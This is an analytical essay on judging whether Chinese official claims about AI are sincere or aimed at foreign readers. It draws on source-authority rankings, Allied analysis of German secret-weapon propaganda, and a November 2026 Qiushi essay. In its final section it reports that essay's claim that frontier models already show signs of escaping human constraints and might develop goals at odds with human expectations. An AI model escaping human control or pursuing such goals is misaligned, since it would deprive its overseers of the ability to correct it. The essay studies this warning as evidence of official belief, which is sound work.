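# Chinese official claims about AI capabilities: internal thinking or messages for foreign readers?

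## Chinese official texts on AI: who writes them and for whom

The Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese state publish many texts about artificial intelligence (AI), including development plans, leaders' speeches, ministry statements, editorials and articles by scholars. Many contain capability claims, which are statements about what AI systems can do or how one country's AI compares with another's. Foreign governments, companies and researchers read the texts to learn what Chinese officials expect from AI and how much it worries them. An official text may record what its authors think, serve to persuade somebody, or both, and readers can rarely tell which from the wording alone.

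Outsiders work mostly from texts that the Party chose to release, because better evidence is hard to get. Students of Chinese politics "face diminishing access to reliable sources", Isaac Kardon writes for the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a RAND study, Howard Wang (2025) notes that access to archives is shrinking and that a 2021 law restricts which data may leave China. When analysts at the Jamestown Foundation tried in 2026 to explain the fall of China's top operational commander, they still counted Party and state media among their critical sources.

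### Three kinds of capability claim

Some claims are about AI in general, whoever builds it. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, has stated that emerging technologies, including AI, could change China's place in the world as the Industrial Revolution changed Britain's. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, collects this and several similar statements. Other general claims are warnings, such as a November 2026 essay in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, that raised the possibility of AI escaping human control.

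Other claims are about the models, chips, computing centres and engineers that China has. Outsiders can check some of these claims. Anyone can download and test a published model, but claims about a closed data centre are much harder for foreign readers to check.

Officials also compare China with other countries, usually the United States. These comparisons depend as much on the measure chosen as on the facts. The Party's favourite measure of national standing, "comprehensive national power", combines economic and military strength with softer factors such as diplomatic strength. The Asan Forum's *The Persistent, Soaring Ambitions of Xi Jinping’s “New Era”* notes that neither the Party nor the government discloses how officials calculate it. Comparisons also easily turn into statements of hope. When Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, said in 2018 that AI could have a "lead goose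 effect", with other countries following wherever China led, he was describing what China could achieve and did not claim that it had already done so.

The same official can be candid about one of these matters but not another. In a single speech, a minister might express a sincere fear of advanced AI, understate the country's computing power and exaggerate its lead in applications.

### The ladder of sources

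Chinese official texts differ in authority, that is, in how far they commit the leadership. Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China’s Forbearance Has Limits*, a study for the US National Defense University, set out the classic ranking, which they built to interpret Chinese threats of force. Wang updates it for the Xi era. For the popular end of the press, the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing “Chicken Soup for the Soul”* draws on conversations with editors inside official outlets. Combined and adapted to AI, their accounts give roughly this order, from most to least authoritative:

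| Source | Whose position it carries | A caution |
|---|---|---|
| Speech by the general secretary or premier | The top leadership | Versions in foreign media have not passed official vetting |
| Party or State Council document | The leadership collectively | Long drafting smooths away disagreement |
| Ministry or agency text | One part of the government | A spokesman's remark ranks well below a formal statement |
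| Editorial or commentary in a Party newspaper or journal | The institution behind the outlet, if the piece is unsigned or bears a known pen name | Most articles in the same pages carry no such backing |
| Article by a state-linked scholar | An individual with some influence | It may be one side of an unfinished argument |
| Popular outlet such as Global Times | Unclear, by design | It may or may not signal official intentions |

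The top two levels overlap, because the report to a Party Congress is both a collectively approved document and a speech by the general secretary. Wang gives such collectively approved documents the most weight in policymaking. The report's drafters work through several thousand suggested revisions over about a year.

Godwin and Miller checked their ranking against past crises. In July 1978 regional officials were protesting about incidents on the Vietnamese border. By late October the foreign ministry was issuing "strong protests" in its own name, and in November the Party newspaper People's Daily escalated to editorials. A statement in the name of the whole government came on 17 February 1979, the day Chinese troops attacked. An attentive reader could have followed the escalation. But in such a crisis the leadership wants its adversary to understand the signal, which is not necessarily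 true of claims about technology.

Less authoritative texts need more careful reading. Global Times belongs to People's Daily but finances itself and has to attract readers. People's Daily can tell it what to write about, and uses it for matters too sensitive for its own pages, so readers cannot tell whether a given column was ordered from above or is an editor's attempt to attract attention. Signed articles by well-placed people pose a different problem. Gao Wen, an AI scientist who led a study session for the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, wrote in People's Daily in 2018 that whoever opens new areas of AI "will command greater discourse power on the international stage". The leaders plainly listened to Gao, but under Godwin and Miller's rules a signed article does not represent the regime's views, even in People's Daily.

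Specialists disagree about parts of the ranking. Tsai and Kao (2013), in *Secret Codes of Political Propaganda*, hold that a People's Daily article by a "special commentator" can outrank an ordinary commentator article, because the office behind it may rank higher than the Propaganda Department. Godwin and Miller place the same byline near the bottom and call it quasi-authoritative. A ranking also does not hold forever. Wang quotes a 1975 assessment in which the CIA complained of opposing views on one subject in a single issue of the official paper, and argues that Xi's tighter control over the media has since made the signal clearer.

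Rank measures authority, not honesty. A congress report binds more people than a newspaper column does, and it can still contain a false number.

### Pen names and readouts

Some articles in the Party press carry a pen name instead of a real person's name. These pen names are collective or disguised bylines, usually puns that sound like an abbreviation of the office or column behind them. The most prominent, "Ren Zhongping", sounds like a shortened form of "People's Daily important commentary". Tsai and Kao matched more than twenty writing teams with the units they serve and give two reasons for the disguise. It lets insiders recognise whose view they are reading without showing outsiders any quarrel inside the Party, and readers tired of official preaching may take it better from what looks like a journalist. Gitter and Fang (2018), in *The Chinese Communist Party’s Use of Homophonous Pen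 Names*, conclude that the names they examined do represent the views of the organ above them.

Working out what a pen name stands for can take time, and the answer is not always certain. In 1991 Deng Xiaoping, whose hold on the propaganda apparatus was slipping, had a small group at a Shanghai newspaper publish arguments for market reform under the name "Huangfu Ping". The meaning of the name came out only later, according to The Diplomat's *Pseudonyms With Chinese Characteristics* (2017). The same article identifies "Guo Ping" as a pen name of the Cyberspace Administration, but a more recent list from the China Media Project gives that agency a different name, "Wang Xingping". The agency may use both names or have changed from one to the other, so anyone reading its commentary on AI needs to know which names are current.

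A readout is a government's own published summary, not a transcript, of a meeting or call. After two leaders talk, each government normally issues one and decides what goes in it. Godwin and Miller's advice on leaders' remarks also applies to readouts: whatever appears in official Chinese media, in Chinese or in translation, has passed official vetting, and a foreign newspaper's account has not. The vetted text is therefore the better guide to what the leadership wants on record, though the foreign account may be closer to what a leader said in the room.

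### Internal documents, the open press and external propaganda

Chinese official texts differ in their intended readers as well as their authority. Wang describes three information systems. Classified documents carry high authority, and outsiders know little about them. Internal documents (*neibu*) circulate among officials on restricted lists, somewhat like American papers marked "For Official Use Only". Open material (*gongkai*) includes newspapers, broadcasts and published decisions.

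Officials are meant to debate policy in the internal system and use the open one for policy that is already settled. In 1986, for instance, a group preparing political reforms spent two days in private debating which phrase should sum up its plan. The phrase it chose, "building a socialist democracy", went into the next congress report. Such fixed phrases (*tifa*) work as instructions, and officials repeat them word for word.

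An internal document is likely to be franker than a newspaper editorial, but it often has less authority, because it may be one researcher's proposal that the leadership later rejected.

The Party uses the term "external propaganda" for communication directed at foreign audiences. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's External Propaganda Activities* (2023), the Propaganda Department issues guidance on particular messages for foreigners, and state media, ministries and Party bodies carry it out. The main outlets include the newspaper China Daily, the broadcaster CGTN and the foreign services of the news agency Xinhua.

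The audiences for these channels overlap. Officials know that foreigners read People's Daily. In October 2025 it ran eight commentaries on the economy by "Zhong Caiwen", a pen name that the China Media Project traces to writers from the Propaganda Department and the Party's economic commission. The commentaries answered "some voices, both internationally and domestically" that saw China's best years for investment as over, and they repeated five times a line that Xi had used with foreign business people. They appeared shortly before a meeting of the Central Committee, the Party's governing assembly, that was to prepare for the next five-year plan. The series was thus meant to reassure investors abroad, doubters at home and officials about to receive new orders.

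Official translators render "comprehensive national power" in several ways, which hides from foreign readers how often the term recurs. The official English is not always milder than the Chinese. The Asan Forum gives an example from the 2017 congress report, where the Chinese text sets the goal of becoming a country with leading national power and influence, and the official English has "a global leader".

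### Four explanations for a claim

Why would a given claim about AI appear in an official text? Four explanations recur.

- Officials believe it.
- They want to move foreigners: to attract investors, impress rivals, reassure neighbours or slow a competitor down.
- They want to move people at home, whether cadres (the Party's officials), companies or the public.
- One agency is arguing for its own role, budget or powers.

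Xi's remark about the lead goose can fit all four explanations at once. Xi may simply have thought it true. Its publication abroad signalled to other governments that China meant to compete. He made the remark to the Politburo, and as it was passed down, ministries and provinces learned where to put their effort. The idea also suited anyone whose work depended on AI having a high priority, such as the scientists and agencies then asking for support.

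Foreigners are most likely to overlook the last explanation, because they tend to treat "Beijing" as one speaker. Tsai and Kao find that the writing teams exist to publicise the policies and perspectives of their own units. In The Scholar's Stage's *The World That China Wants (III)*, Tanner Greer describes how a leader announces a broad slogan, and think tanks and ministries then compete to attach their own projects to it. Official bodies sometimes contradict each other in public, as the Propaganda Department and a foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, at first did over the origins of COVID-19 (Thibaut 2023, *Chinese Discourse Power*, a report for the Atlantic Council).

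The explanations can all be true at once, so evidence for one is not evidence against the others. Showing that a text was written for foreigners does not show whether it is false or whether its writers believe it. People often confuse audience, accuracy and sincerity. In 2025, People's Daily published commentaries under the pen name "Zhong Sheng" arguing that American tariffs would hurt the American economy. The Lowy Institute's *Behind Zhong Sheng Pseudonym* finds that they cited American history and American voices to influence debate in the United States. The commentaries were meant to persuade foreigners, but Americans were making the same argument themselves, and the writers may well have agreed with it.

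A claim made to a domestic audience can also be sincere but false. For example, an official may repeat a performance figure to cadres without knowing that a company invented it. Or a ministry may tell foreigners that Chinese chips lag behind while wrongly believing that they don't. In that case the public claim is true, although the ministry doesn't believe it.

### The general case for sincerity, and for messaging

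The strongest argument for taking Party texts at their word is that the Party relies largely on published language to steer a huge bureaucracy whose members have interests of their own. According to the Asan Forum's article, which cites the China scholars Timothy Heath and Rush Doshi, officials formulate the Party's assessments through elaborate processes that take years, and institutions must then justify their work in those terms. The Party also devotes enormous resources to explaining its doctrine to officials and making them show how they apply it. The South China Morning Post's *China’s Communist Party orders cells to make Xi Jinping Thought a priority* describes an order that required regular study of Xi's speeches in every Party cell, for more than 98 million members and cadres.

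If leaders filled those texts with things they did not mean, their own officials would carry out the wrong policy. That risk distinguishes the texts from "cheap talk", messages that have no direct consequences for the sender. Greer reads congress reports this way, as the "executive summary" of a plan that will guide the Party, army and state for five years.

The Party needs to tell officials accurately what it wants them to do, but it can exaggerate the reasons. To get provinces to invest in AI, a leader may describe it as more promising than the leader privately believes, and the provinces will still invest in the right thing. Texts written for officials are therefore fairly reliable on goals and priorities, but less reliable on AI capabilities.

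The case that official AI claims are messages for foreign readers rests on the Party's own plans for communicating with foreigners. In *1 Key for 1 Lock*, a report for the security company Recorded Future, Thorne (2022) traces a doctrine called "precise communication", which borrows the advertising practice of dividing an audience into segments and giving each its own message. In 2021 Xi told the Politburo to fit China's communication to different regions, countries and groups. In a manual, the Propaganda Department tells cadres to study foreign audiences' values and ways of thinking and to adopt "targeted" and "differentiated" tactics. Thibaut describes the larger aim as "discourse power", the ability to set the terms of international debate. On AI in particular, Colville and colleagues list "international signaling on AI safety" among the ways China carries out its AI strategy.

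In testimony to Congress published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2023), Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said Chinese leaders use "dual messaging", with deceptive propaganda for foreigners and authoritative guidance for Party members. As one example, Pottinger said they publicly urged peace talks over Ukraine while privately working to supply Russia with lethal arms.

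The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Pottinger trusts what the Party tells its members. Thorne's evidence that the Party tailors its messages comes largely from instructions in Xi's speeches, a Party manual and People's Daily, so the argument also depends on those instructions being sincere. A communicator can tailor a message without lying by choosing which true statements to give each audience. The camps still disagree about the many texts that address officials and foreigners together, which include most important statements about AI.

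### Weighing a text: the likelihood ratio

Probability theory offers a way to keep this reasoning honest. Take two rival explanations that cannot both be true. Because the four explanations above are compatible, the rivals have to be something like "the officials behind this claim believe it" and "they do not". The odds are how many times more probable the first is than the second. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the text is if the first explanation is true than if the second is. Then:

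**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the reader's odds before seeing the text, and the posterior odds are those after.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts at even odds on whether officials believe a warning about dangerous AI. An article giving the warning in an English-language state newspaper might be 60 percent likely whether officials believe it or don't believe it but want to look responsible abroad, so seeing the article leaves the odds even. If the same warning appears in an internal order that holds back a profitable Chinese product, the odds change. Such an order might be 20 percent likely if officials believe the warning and 2 percent likely if they don't, which moves the odds to ten to one that officials believe it.

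If a text is equally likely to appear under every explanation, it doesn't help a reader choose between them, however dramatic its language or senior its author. Official statements that AI is important or that China favours cooperation usually have this problem.

Ten official articles containing the same sentence may amount to only one piece of evidence. Editors at official print newspapers told a writer for the Australian Institute of International Affairs that every line should have a "source", ideally a leader's speech or earlier official copy, and Wang says officials repeat a leader's phrase to display loyalty. It is more informative when a senior official drops or replaces the phrase, since anyone wanting to look loyal would have repeated it.

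## German secret-weapon propaganda: outside readings checked against captured records

People who interpret Chinese official texts seldom find out whether they were right, but the Allied analysts who interpreted German propaganda in the Second World War did, because the victors captured German government files and the diary of Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. Alexander George, one of the American analysts, later compared the group's wartime inferences with what the Germans had written in private. His *Propaganda Analysis* (1959) is still the best-documented test of whether outsiders can infer a government's private beliefs from its public claims.

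### Counting words or asking about purpose

The American analysts worked for the Foreign Broadcast Intelligence Service, which monitored foreign radio. Its organiser, Harold Graves, did not know how to analyse propaganda until someone suggested that a scientific approach meant classifying and counting. According to the CIA's *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), an internal memorandum on the history of this work, the analysts tried counting but soon gave it up, abandoning a complex coding system that the psychologist Jerome Bruner had helped build. They also found the political scientist Harold Lasswell's methods too crude to answer their questions and too slow to meet their deadlines.

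A count of how often German radio promised retaliation for Allied bombing would also have been hard to interpret. It might have risen because a new weapon was nearly ready, or because the bombing had made Germans despair and Goebbels had nothing else to offer them. It might have fallen because the weapon had failed, or because it would soon be used and surprise had become valuable.

George said the analysts instead reasoned backward along a chain. A government's situation shapes its leaders' estimates and expectations, which shape their policy. Propagandists take a goal from that policy and choose a technique to achieve it, which produces the broadcast. The analyst starts from the broadcast and asks what goal would lead this speaker to say this to this audience at this moment, then what belief or plan would give the speaker that goal. In George's article *Prediction of Political Action by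 Means of Propaganda Analysis* (1956), the analyst checks each step with a mental experiment, changing one assumption and asking whether the propaganda would then have been different, which is the likelihood ratio expressed in words.

Graves told Congress in 1944 that German stories about enemy atrocities might mean the war was going badly for Germany. He compared them to a boy who comes home from a fight and, when his parents ask who won, answers that the other boy didn't fight fair, which tells them that he lost.

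The parents can draw that conclusion because they know how boys talk. An analyst of a foreign government has to learn how it talks from old files, and the CIA memorandum gives two Chinese cases. In 1971 China's foreign ministry issued its 496th "serious warning" about American aircraft in Chinese airspace. China had not acted after the first 495, so an analyst could safely expect it not to act this time. In December 1978, two months before the attack on Vietnam that Godwin and Miller studied, Chinese warnings contained threats that, according to the files, China had last used before its 1962 war with India.

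Counting was useful in the first of those cases, and George criticised the wartime analysts for sometimes neglecting it. A CIA review of *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George* replied that the real question was how best to combine the two methods for each problem.

### The promise of retaliation

In 1943, as Allied bombers wrecked German cities, Goebbels promised *Vergeltung*, or retaliation. Rumours spread of giant guns, rockets and even atom bombs. *Nazi Domestic Propaganda and Popular Response, 1943-45* (Kirwin, 1979) follows the campaign through German records. By early summer, the promise was helping German morale more than anything else.

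Outsiders had good reason to ignore the secret-weapon story, since a desperate government might make such threats with or without a weapon. Goebbels was also threatening the British with a "terrible reply", and Time's *The Enemy* described two London newspapers dismissing the story as pure propaganda. A British wartime paper in the History Commons collection pointed out that the Germans had talked about a secret weapon throughout the war, and said that the return of such talk when things were going badly was "not by itself significant of German intentions".

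British propaganda analysts got further by considering how a false promise of retaliation would hurt Goebbels at home. According to the CIA review, they assumed that German propaganda would not deliberately mislead the German people about something so important. Germans under bombardment would notice if no retaliation came, and they would blame the leaders who had promised it. The analysts concluded that Germany had some kind of new weapon.

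The analysts used the same reasoning to estimate when German leaders expected to use the weapon. If Goebbels was afraid of disappointing people, he would not start promising too early. They estimated that he would allow at most three months between promise and delivery, and they could revise the expected date when the propaganda changed.

The British had evidence besides the propaganda. A scientific intelligence report of June 1943, which German History in Documents and Images publishes as *Miracle Weapons*, already discussed German long-range rockets, and the Air Ministry believed that installations in northern France were launching sites. But the missiles took so long to arrive that some senior Allied officers suspected a hoax meant to draw bombers away from better targets. The propaganda was evidence against that theory, because keeping up such a hoax would have required Goebbels to deceive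 millions of Germans for months about the thing they most wanted.

### What the German records showed

The weapon existed, and the first V-1 flying bombs hit London in mid-June 1944. Goebbels wrote in his diary in September 1943 that, according to Hitler, British raids on the Peenemünde research station and on launching sites had delayed preparations by four to eight weeks. George counts this entry as partly verifying the British analysis.

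The records also support the assumption about false hopes. In early July 1943 a Nazi Party report warned that if retaliation did not come that year, trust in the leadership would "reach zero point". The propagandists had just learned that the weapon would not be ready for some time. On 6 July they forbade the press to discuss retaliation except when reporting ministers' speeches, and in September they reminded Party representatives not to name a date. Kirwin found that many ordinary Germans had reasoned as the British analysts did, believing that the leaders could not afford to destroy their credibility with false predictions.

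The ban came six weeks before the raid on Peenemünde on 17 August. An analyst who noticed the press going quiet that summer could have correctly inferred a delay, but could easily have made the mistake of blaming the raid.

The rule about timing failed badly that winter. Hitler had promised retaliation again in September and November, and Kirwin concludes that by the end of the year the propagandists themselves seem to have believed it was close. On 5 December the journalist Schwarz van Berk wrote that the date no longer depended on technical completion and that "the ball is rolling". Other newspapers predicted a turning point in the war, and many Germans expected the retaliation by Christmas. An analyst who applied the three-month limit to those articles would have expected the weapon by early March, but it came more than three months later.

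The propagandists were mistaken themselves, so they had not broken the rule against knowingly raising false hopes. Even an analyst who read their articles perfectly could have learned only what they believed.

The German press had also wrongly said that retaliation would eliminate Britain as a base for attacks on Germany. According to the news report *Goebbels Loses Faith In Secret Weapons* (Papers Past), Goebbels was telling readers at the end of August 1944 that it would be foolish to expect new weapons to change the war overnight. The British correctly inferred that a weapon existed, but anyone who considered the promised effects equally reliable would have been badly misled.

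Broken promises hurt the regime less than many people expected. *Secret Weapons*, a newspaper article in Papers Past, quotes an Austrian refugee who predicted in November 1943 that German morale would quickly crumble if the weapon had not appeared by Christmas. Christmas passed without it, and many Germans were bitter, but they did not give up hope altogether, since for many that would have meant admitting that the war was lost. The regime also gained time by bombing London again between January and March 1944.

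The assumption behind the British inference can be put as a rough condition. Leaders gain from a false promise when

**G > p × C**

where *G* is what the promise gains them now, *C* is what it costs them if the audience finds out, and *p* is the probability that the audience finds out while the leaders still care. The British inference was strong because bombed civilians were certain to notice if nothing happened, and Nazi officials feared the consequences. It would have been weaker late in the war, when the leaders badly needed hope at once and had less of a future to protect.

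### How often the Americans were right

George found that 81 percent of the American inferences that could be checked against surviving records were accurate, which is impressive for people working mainly from enemy broadcasts. But the figure leaves out inferences the records couldn't settle and mixes easy questions with hard ones, so a reader can't treat it as the probability that any particular inference is correct.

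American analysts interpreted the secret-weapon propaganda less well than the British did, but they correctly read a related campaign in which German newspapers played up the Luftwaffe's small raids on Britain. In June 1943 they noticed that this coverage dropped as soon as Allied bombing of Germany paused, and they concluded that it was meant to console bombed Germans. A German press order from that August supports their conclusion. The order required newspapers to give the raids more attention so that readers would not think nothing was happening against England.

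The Americans failed over North Africa, which the Allies invaded in November 1942, because nobody had briefed them to look for signs that the Germans were worried about an attack there. The British analysts had been briefed to do so. The Americans kept searching German propaganda for clues about a landing across the English Channel or in northern Europe. Their failure shows that purpose-based reading depends on having the right possibilities in mind.

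Surprise attacks are difficult for a different reason. Leaders may not prepare the public if doing so would warn the enemy, so silence may mean either that nothing is planned or that something important is. George also distinguished actions that would shock a government's own people, such as severe measures against part of the population, from welcome news, such as a powerful new weapon. Leaders have more reason to prepare people for the shocking actions.

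The method was most useful where other intelligence was poor. In May 1943 an American general returned from conferences in Washington believing that Germany would soon attack Russia on a "monstrous" scale. Goebbels's diary for the same month mentions only a limited offensive towards Kursk, and no German offensive that year matched those of the previous two summers. George uses the episode to show how hard it was for Allied intelligence to establish what Germany intended in the East.

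American analysts later applied the method to China. *Propanal* (Terrazas, 2021), a US Army thesis, describes their work after Chinese troops entered the Korean War in 1950. Other intelligence organisations were reporting about 18,000 Chinese "volunteers". On 1 November, the propaganda analysts estimated at least 100,000, judging only by how unusual the Chinese propaganda campaign was. Their estimate was much closer to the truth. Even so, the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence thought it "hazardous" to draw conclusions from propaganda about anything except the propaganda itself. The analysts' own reports came to carry a warning that readers should test such inferences against other evidence.

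### Applying the method to Chinese claims about AI

The Chinese Communist Party, like the Nazi regime, can harm itself by misleading its own people. The condition above helps to show which AI claims this risk makes more believable. If the leadership tells provinces that Chinese chips will be good enough for their new computing centres by a certain year, and that is false, the provinces will waste money and everyone involved will know. A general statement that AI will transform the economy, or a warning that AI might one day escape human control, has no deadline, so hardly anyone can prove the speaker wrong. The warning may still harm the Party, for instance by making officials hesitate over projects that it wants, but readers have to show that harm separately.

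If Chinese leaders promise their own officials a breakthrough, they probably expect one, but they may be as wrong as the German propagandists were in December 1943.

The intended audience is harder to identify for Chinese texts than for German wartime propaganda. Wartime analysts could compare what Germany told its own people with what it told foreigners, and the CIA review calls such comparisons valuable. Even then the two audiences were not fully separate, since some Germans suspected that the whole retaliation campaign was a trick to frighten the British and provoke the Allies into invading prematurely. Chinese officials know that foreigners will read even what they write for domestic newspapers, though they still have to deal with how Chinese readers react to their claims.

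The state of AI technology is in dispute, whereas the state of the V-1 no longer was once it had started falling on London. Comparisons between countries depend so much on the measure chosen that someone repeating George's study today could not mark some claims as right or wrong, even with a complete Chinese archive. A published Chinese model is easier to check than a V-1 was in 1943, but testing it cannot show what officials believe about it.

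Readers of Chinese AI statements also have few precedents. The analyst of 1971 could look back at 495 warnings and what had followed each one. Chinese leaders have been talking about advanced AI for only a few years, and many of their predictions are for dates that have not yet arrived. There is no captured archive to check readings of their claims against, so nobody can calculate an accuracy rate as George did for Germany. The nearest substitutes are the occasional leaked transcript and speeches that the Party publishes long after leaders gave them.

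## The Qiushi essay of November 2026 on AI escaping human control

On 16 November 2026 Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's (青原, 2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") in its 22nd issue of the year. Most of the essay is about international institutions, but one sentence drew attention abroad. In it, Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, already show signs of breaking away from human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and there might even be major risks to human survival.

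The sentence claims that the signs already exist and makes two guesses about the future, each hedged with "might". It names no model, laboratory, test or country. The next paragraph, on inequality between countries, cites the World Bank for its figures, so the author was willing to name a source when one was available.

### What the essay argues

The first part of the essay gives four reasons why AI is hard to govern: the technology keeps changing, its risks cross borders, poor countries lack the means to take part, and societies disagree about ethics. In the passage on risks, Qing Yuan gives increasingly serious examples, starting with faked recordings of politicians, then automated attacks on the water and power systems of several cities, and then military systems whose misjudgements could escalate a conflict. The warning about human survival comes last. Qing Yuan concludes that such risks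 cross borders and no country can deal with them alone.

The second part explains why cooperation has fallen behind. Negotiations take years, forums overlap, and countries read the same principles differently. The last obstacle is political, because "certain countries", a phrase Chinese writers commonly use for the United States, have imposed repeated export controls and formed exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. Qing Yuan blames this conduct for the lack of progress on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment.

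The third part presents Xi Jinping's July speech on AI as the guide to a solution. It says countries should share tools for detecting risks, choose their own regulatory models and give developing countries computing power and training. Since broad agreement is out of reach for now, they should start with topics of "low sensitivity", such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. The essay does not call for slower AI development. It says regulators should set red lines but leave industry reasonable room to experiment. The last paragraph compares AI to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* in a day, and says people must learn to ride it.

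Following George's mental experiment of changing one assumption at a time, suppose first that Qing Yuan did not believe the warning and only wanted to argue for cooperation and against export controls. The warning would help the case for cooperation, since a danger to everybody is a good reason to cooperate. But it would weaken the case against export controls. The essay accuses other countries of treating too much of AI as a security matter, and the possibility that AI could end humanity is a strong reason to treat it as one and to keep advanced chips away from rivals. An author who cared only about export controls could have stopped at the attacks on water systems. This is slight evidence that the warning was sincere.

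If Qing Yuan did believe that models are already showing signs of escape, the essay's proposals are oddly mild, because cooperation on disaster relief would not reveal whether a model was escaping control. The essay does call for early-warning and emergency-response systems and says that AI must always remain under human control, but that passage repeats Xi's July speech almost word for word, as the translation in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* shows. Qing Yuan could argue that rivals need practice on easy subjects before they can manage hard ones, but that makes much less sense if models are already showing signs of escape than if the danger is decades away.

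### "Explosion" or "burst"

The Chinese term for the possible source of the dangerous goals is 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*). The obvious English translation is "intelligence explosion", an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. Good reasoned that a machine able to design better machines could set off rapid improvements that would leave human intelligence far behind. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes the modern version as "AI building AI in a recursive loop".

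Some Chinese readers take the term more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that discusses the essay's reception. The word *baofa* can describe a volcanic eruption, the outbreak of a war or any sudden surge. Qing Yuan did not use the more literal Chinese rendering of Good's phrase, 智能爆炸 (*zhineng baozha*), which contains the word for a bomb going off.

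Other parts of the essay support the stricter reading. Qing Yuan calls AI capable of "autonomous iteration" and writes that advanced agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, already show features of continuous self-evolution. This is close to Good's idea. But ChinaTalk finds that many Chinese scientists interested in self-improving AI don't expect a rapid explosion in software alone. They think human-level intelligence will require interaction with the physical world. If Qing Yuan learned about the subject from them, the essay might be describing something less specific than Good's idea.

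The warning depends only partly on how *baofa* is translated. If the word only means a surge, the sentence no longer contains a theory of how AI would outrun people, but the AI it describes still develops unexpected goals and may threaten human survival. The danger may even sound closer, since a surge in AI is already under way. The translation matters more for the idea's origin, because the strict reading would mean that the author had borrowed a technical idea from Western writing about AI risk.

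Another ambiguous word in the sentence is *anquan* (安全), which can mean either "safety" or "security". An official who warns of *anquan* risks may therefore be thinking of accidents, hostile foreigners or politically unwelcome content. In 2025 the China Media Project criticised a growing belief among Western researchers that Chinese and Western views of AI safety were converging, and pointed out that the terms were still vague. The ambiguity matters little here because Qing Yuan specifies that the risk is to human survival and arises from the AI's own goals.

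### Who is Qing Yuan?

Qiushi printed the name Qing Yuan without a job title or institution. In May, the journal had published *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, an article on the state of AI competition by Yu Xiaohui (2026). It did identify Yu, as president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute.

A byline without an affiliation suggests a pen name. In *中共內部的政治暗碼* ("Political codes inside the Chinese Communist Party"), Tsai notes that individual leaders as well as institutions have set up writing groups, so even a confirmed pen name does not always belong to an institution.

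Unlike "Ren Zhongping", Qing Yuan doesn't obviously abbreviate anything. It is the name of a district in Jiangxi province and sounds the same as a phrase meaning "to clear the source" (清源), but neither fact identifies an author. The essay does not carry the established pen name of Qiushi's editors, Qiu Shi (秋石), which sounds like the journal's title.

No public source appears to identify Qing Yuan, who may be a team in a ministry or Party department, a group inside the journal, or one person, perhaps writing under a real name. The essay could therefore rank as high on the ladder of sources as a ministry's text or as low as a single scholar's article. If a foreign ministry team wrote it, the case for reading it as a diplomatic message would be stronger, while if a science ministry team did, there would be more reason to suspect that technical advice informed the warning.

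Qiushi's editors approved the sentence, whoever wrote it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, describes Qiushi as a publication of deputy-ministerial rank under the Central Committee and the Central Party School, and values it for early signs of changes in policy. Provincial and ministerial leaders write many of its articles. Its editors would be unlikely to print a sentence about human extinction if they expected the leadership to object. Its publication shows that the claim was permissible in November 2026, but not that any leader believed it.

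### Signs of a foreign audience

The essay's subject suggests that it is meant for foreign readers. Qing Yuan advises "the international community" and countries in general, and assigns no task to any Chinese ministry, province or company. Only foreign governments could act on the complaint about export controls.

The essay might interest readers in developing countries as well as those in Washington, and perhaps developing countries are its main foreign audience. It cites World Bank figures according to which a few developed countries have 87 percent of large AI models, 86 percent of AI start-ups and 91 percent of the venture capital in the field. It promises developing countries computing power, training and inexpensive applications, and it promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in 2026. Officials in Africa or Southeast Asia would see this as an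 offer, and the warning about survival adds little to it.

The essay appeared three days before Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen, which seems to fit a message to Americans better but could be a coincidence. Qiushi comes out twice a month, and its tenth issue of 2026 appeared in mid-May and its 22nd in mid-November, both on schedule. With an issue about every fifteen days, roughly one summit in five would fall within three days after an issue by chance.

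The editors could still choose what went into the issue, and they knew which diplomatic events were coming. Shenzhen was about to host the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. On the day the essay appeared, the state news portal 中国网 published *习近平：携手共建亚太命运共同体* (2026), an article under Xi's name about building an Asia-Pacific community. Washington and Beijing had also agreed on 26 September to set up a formal dialogue on AI, with a session planned for November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). These events made an essay about AI governance topical that month for readers in China as well as abroad, so the timing is only weak evidence of a message to Trump's delegation.

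Some Americans would certainly have been interested in a Chinese warning. In *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), Thompson, an American journalist, describes a common argument in conversations about AI safety that America must slow down before someone builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't unless China does, and China won't. A Chinese author who wanted to influence that debate would hint that China might slow down under some conditions. Qing Yuan doesn't hint at this or ask the United States to slow down. The essay therefore gives little support to the suspicion that its warning was meant to hold back a competitor.

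Qiushi's English edition is a separate journal published every two months, according to its listing in NCPSSD, a Chinese database of academic journals (*求是:英文版*, 2025). It does not appear to have carried the essay by early December. If it never does, that will count a little against the idea that the warning was mainly for foreigners. Its absence so far is almost no evidence either way, because the edition may not have reached November's articles yet. Foreign specialists did not need a translation in any case, since jacquesthibs had published a long English discussion of the essay by 21 November.

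### Signs of seriousness at home

The essay appeared in Chinese in Qiushi, the journal that explains the leadership's thinking to officials. If the only aim had been to impress foreigners, an English article in China Daily would have been enough, without telling Chinese cadres that AI might threaten human survival.

However, Qing Yuan limited the risk of making those cadres hesitate over AI projects by reassuring industry that it has room to experiment and ending the essay with the image of riding the horse. The warning also has no deadline, so issuing it carried little risk, though still some.

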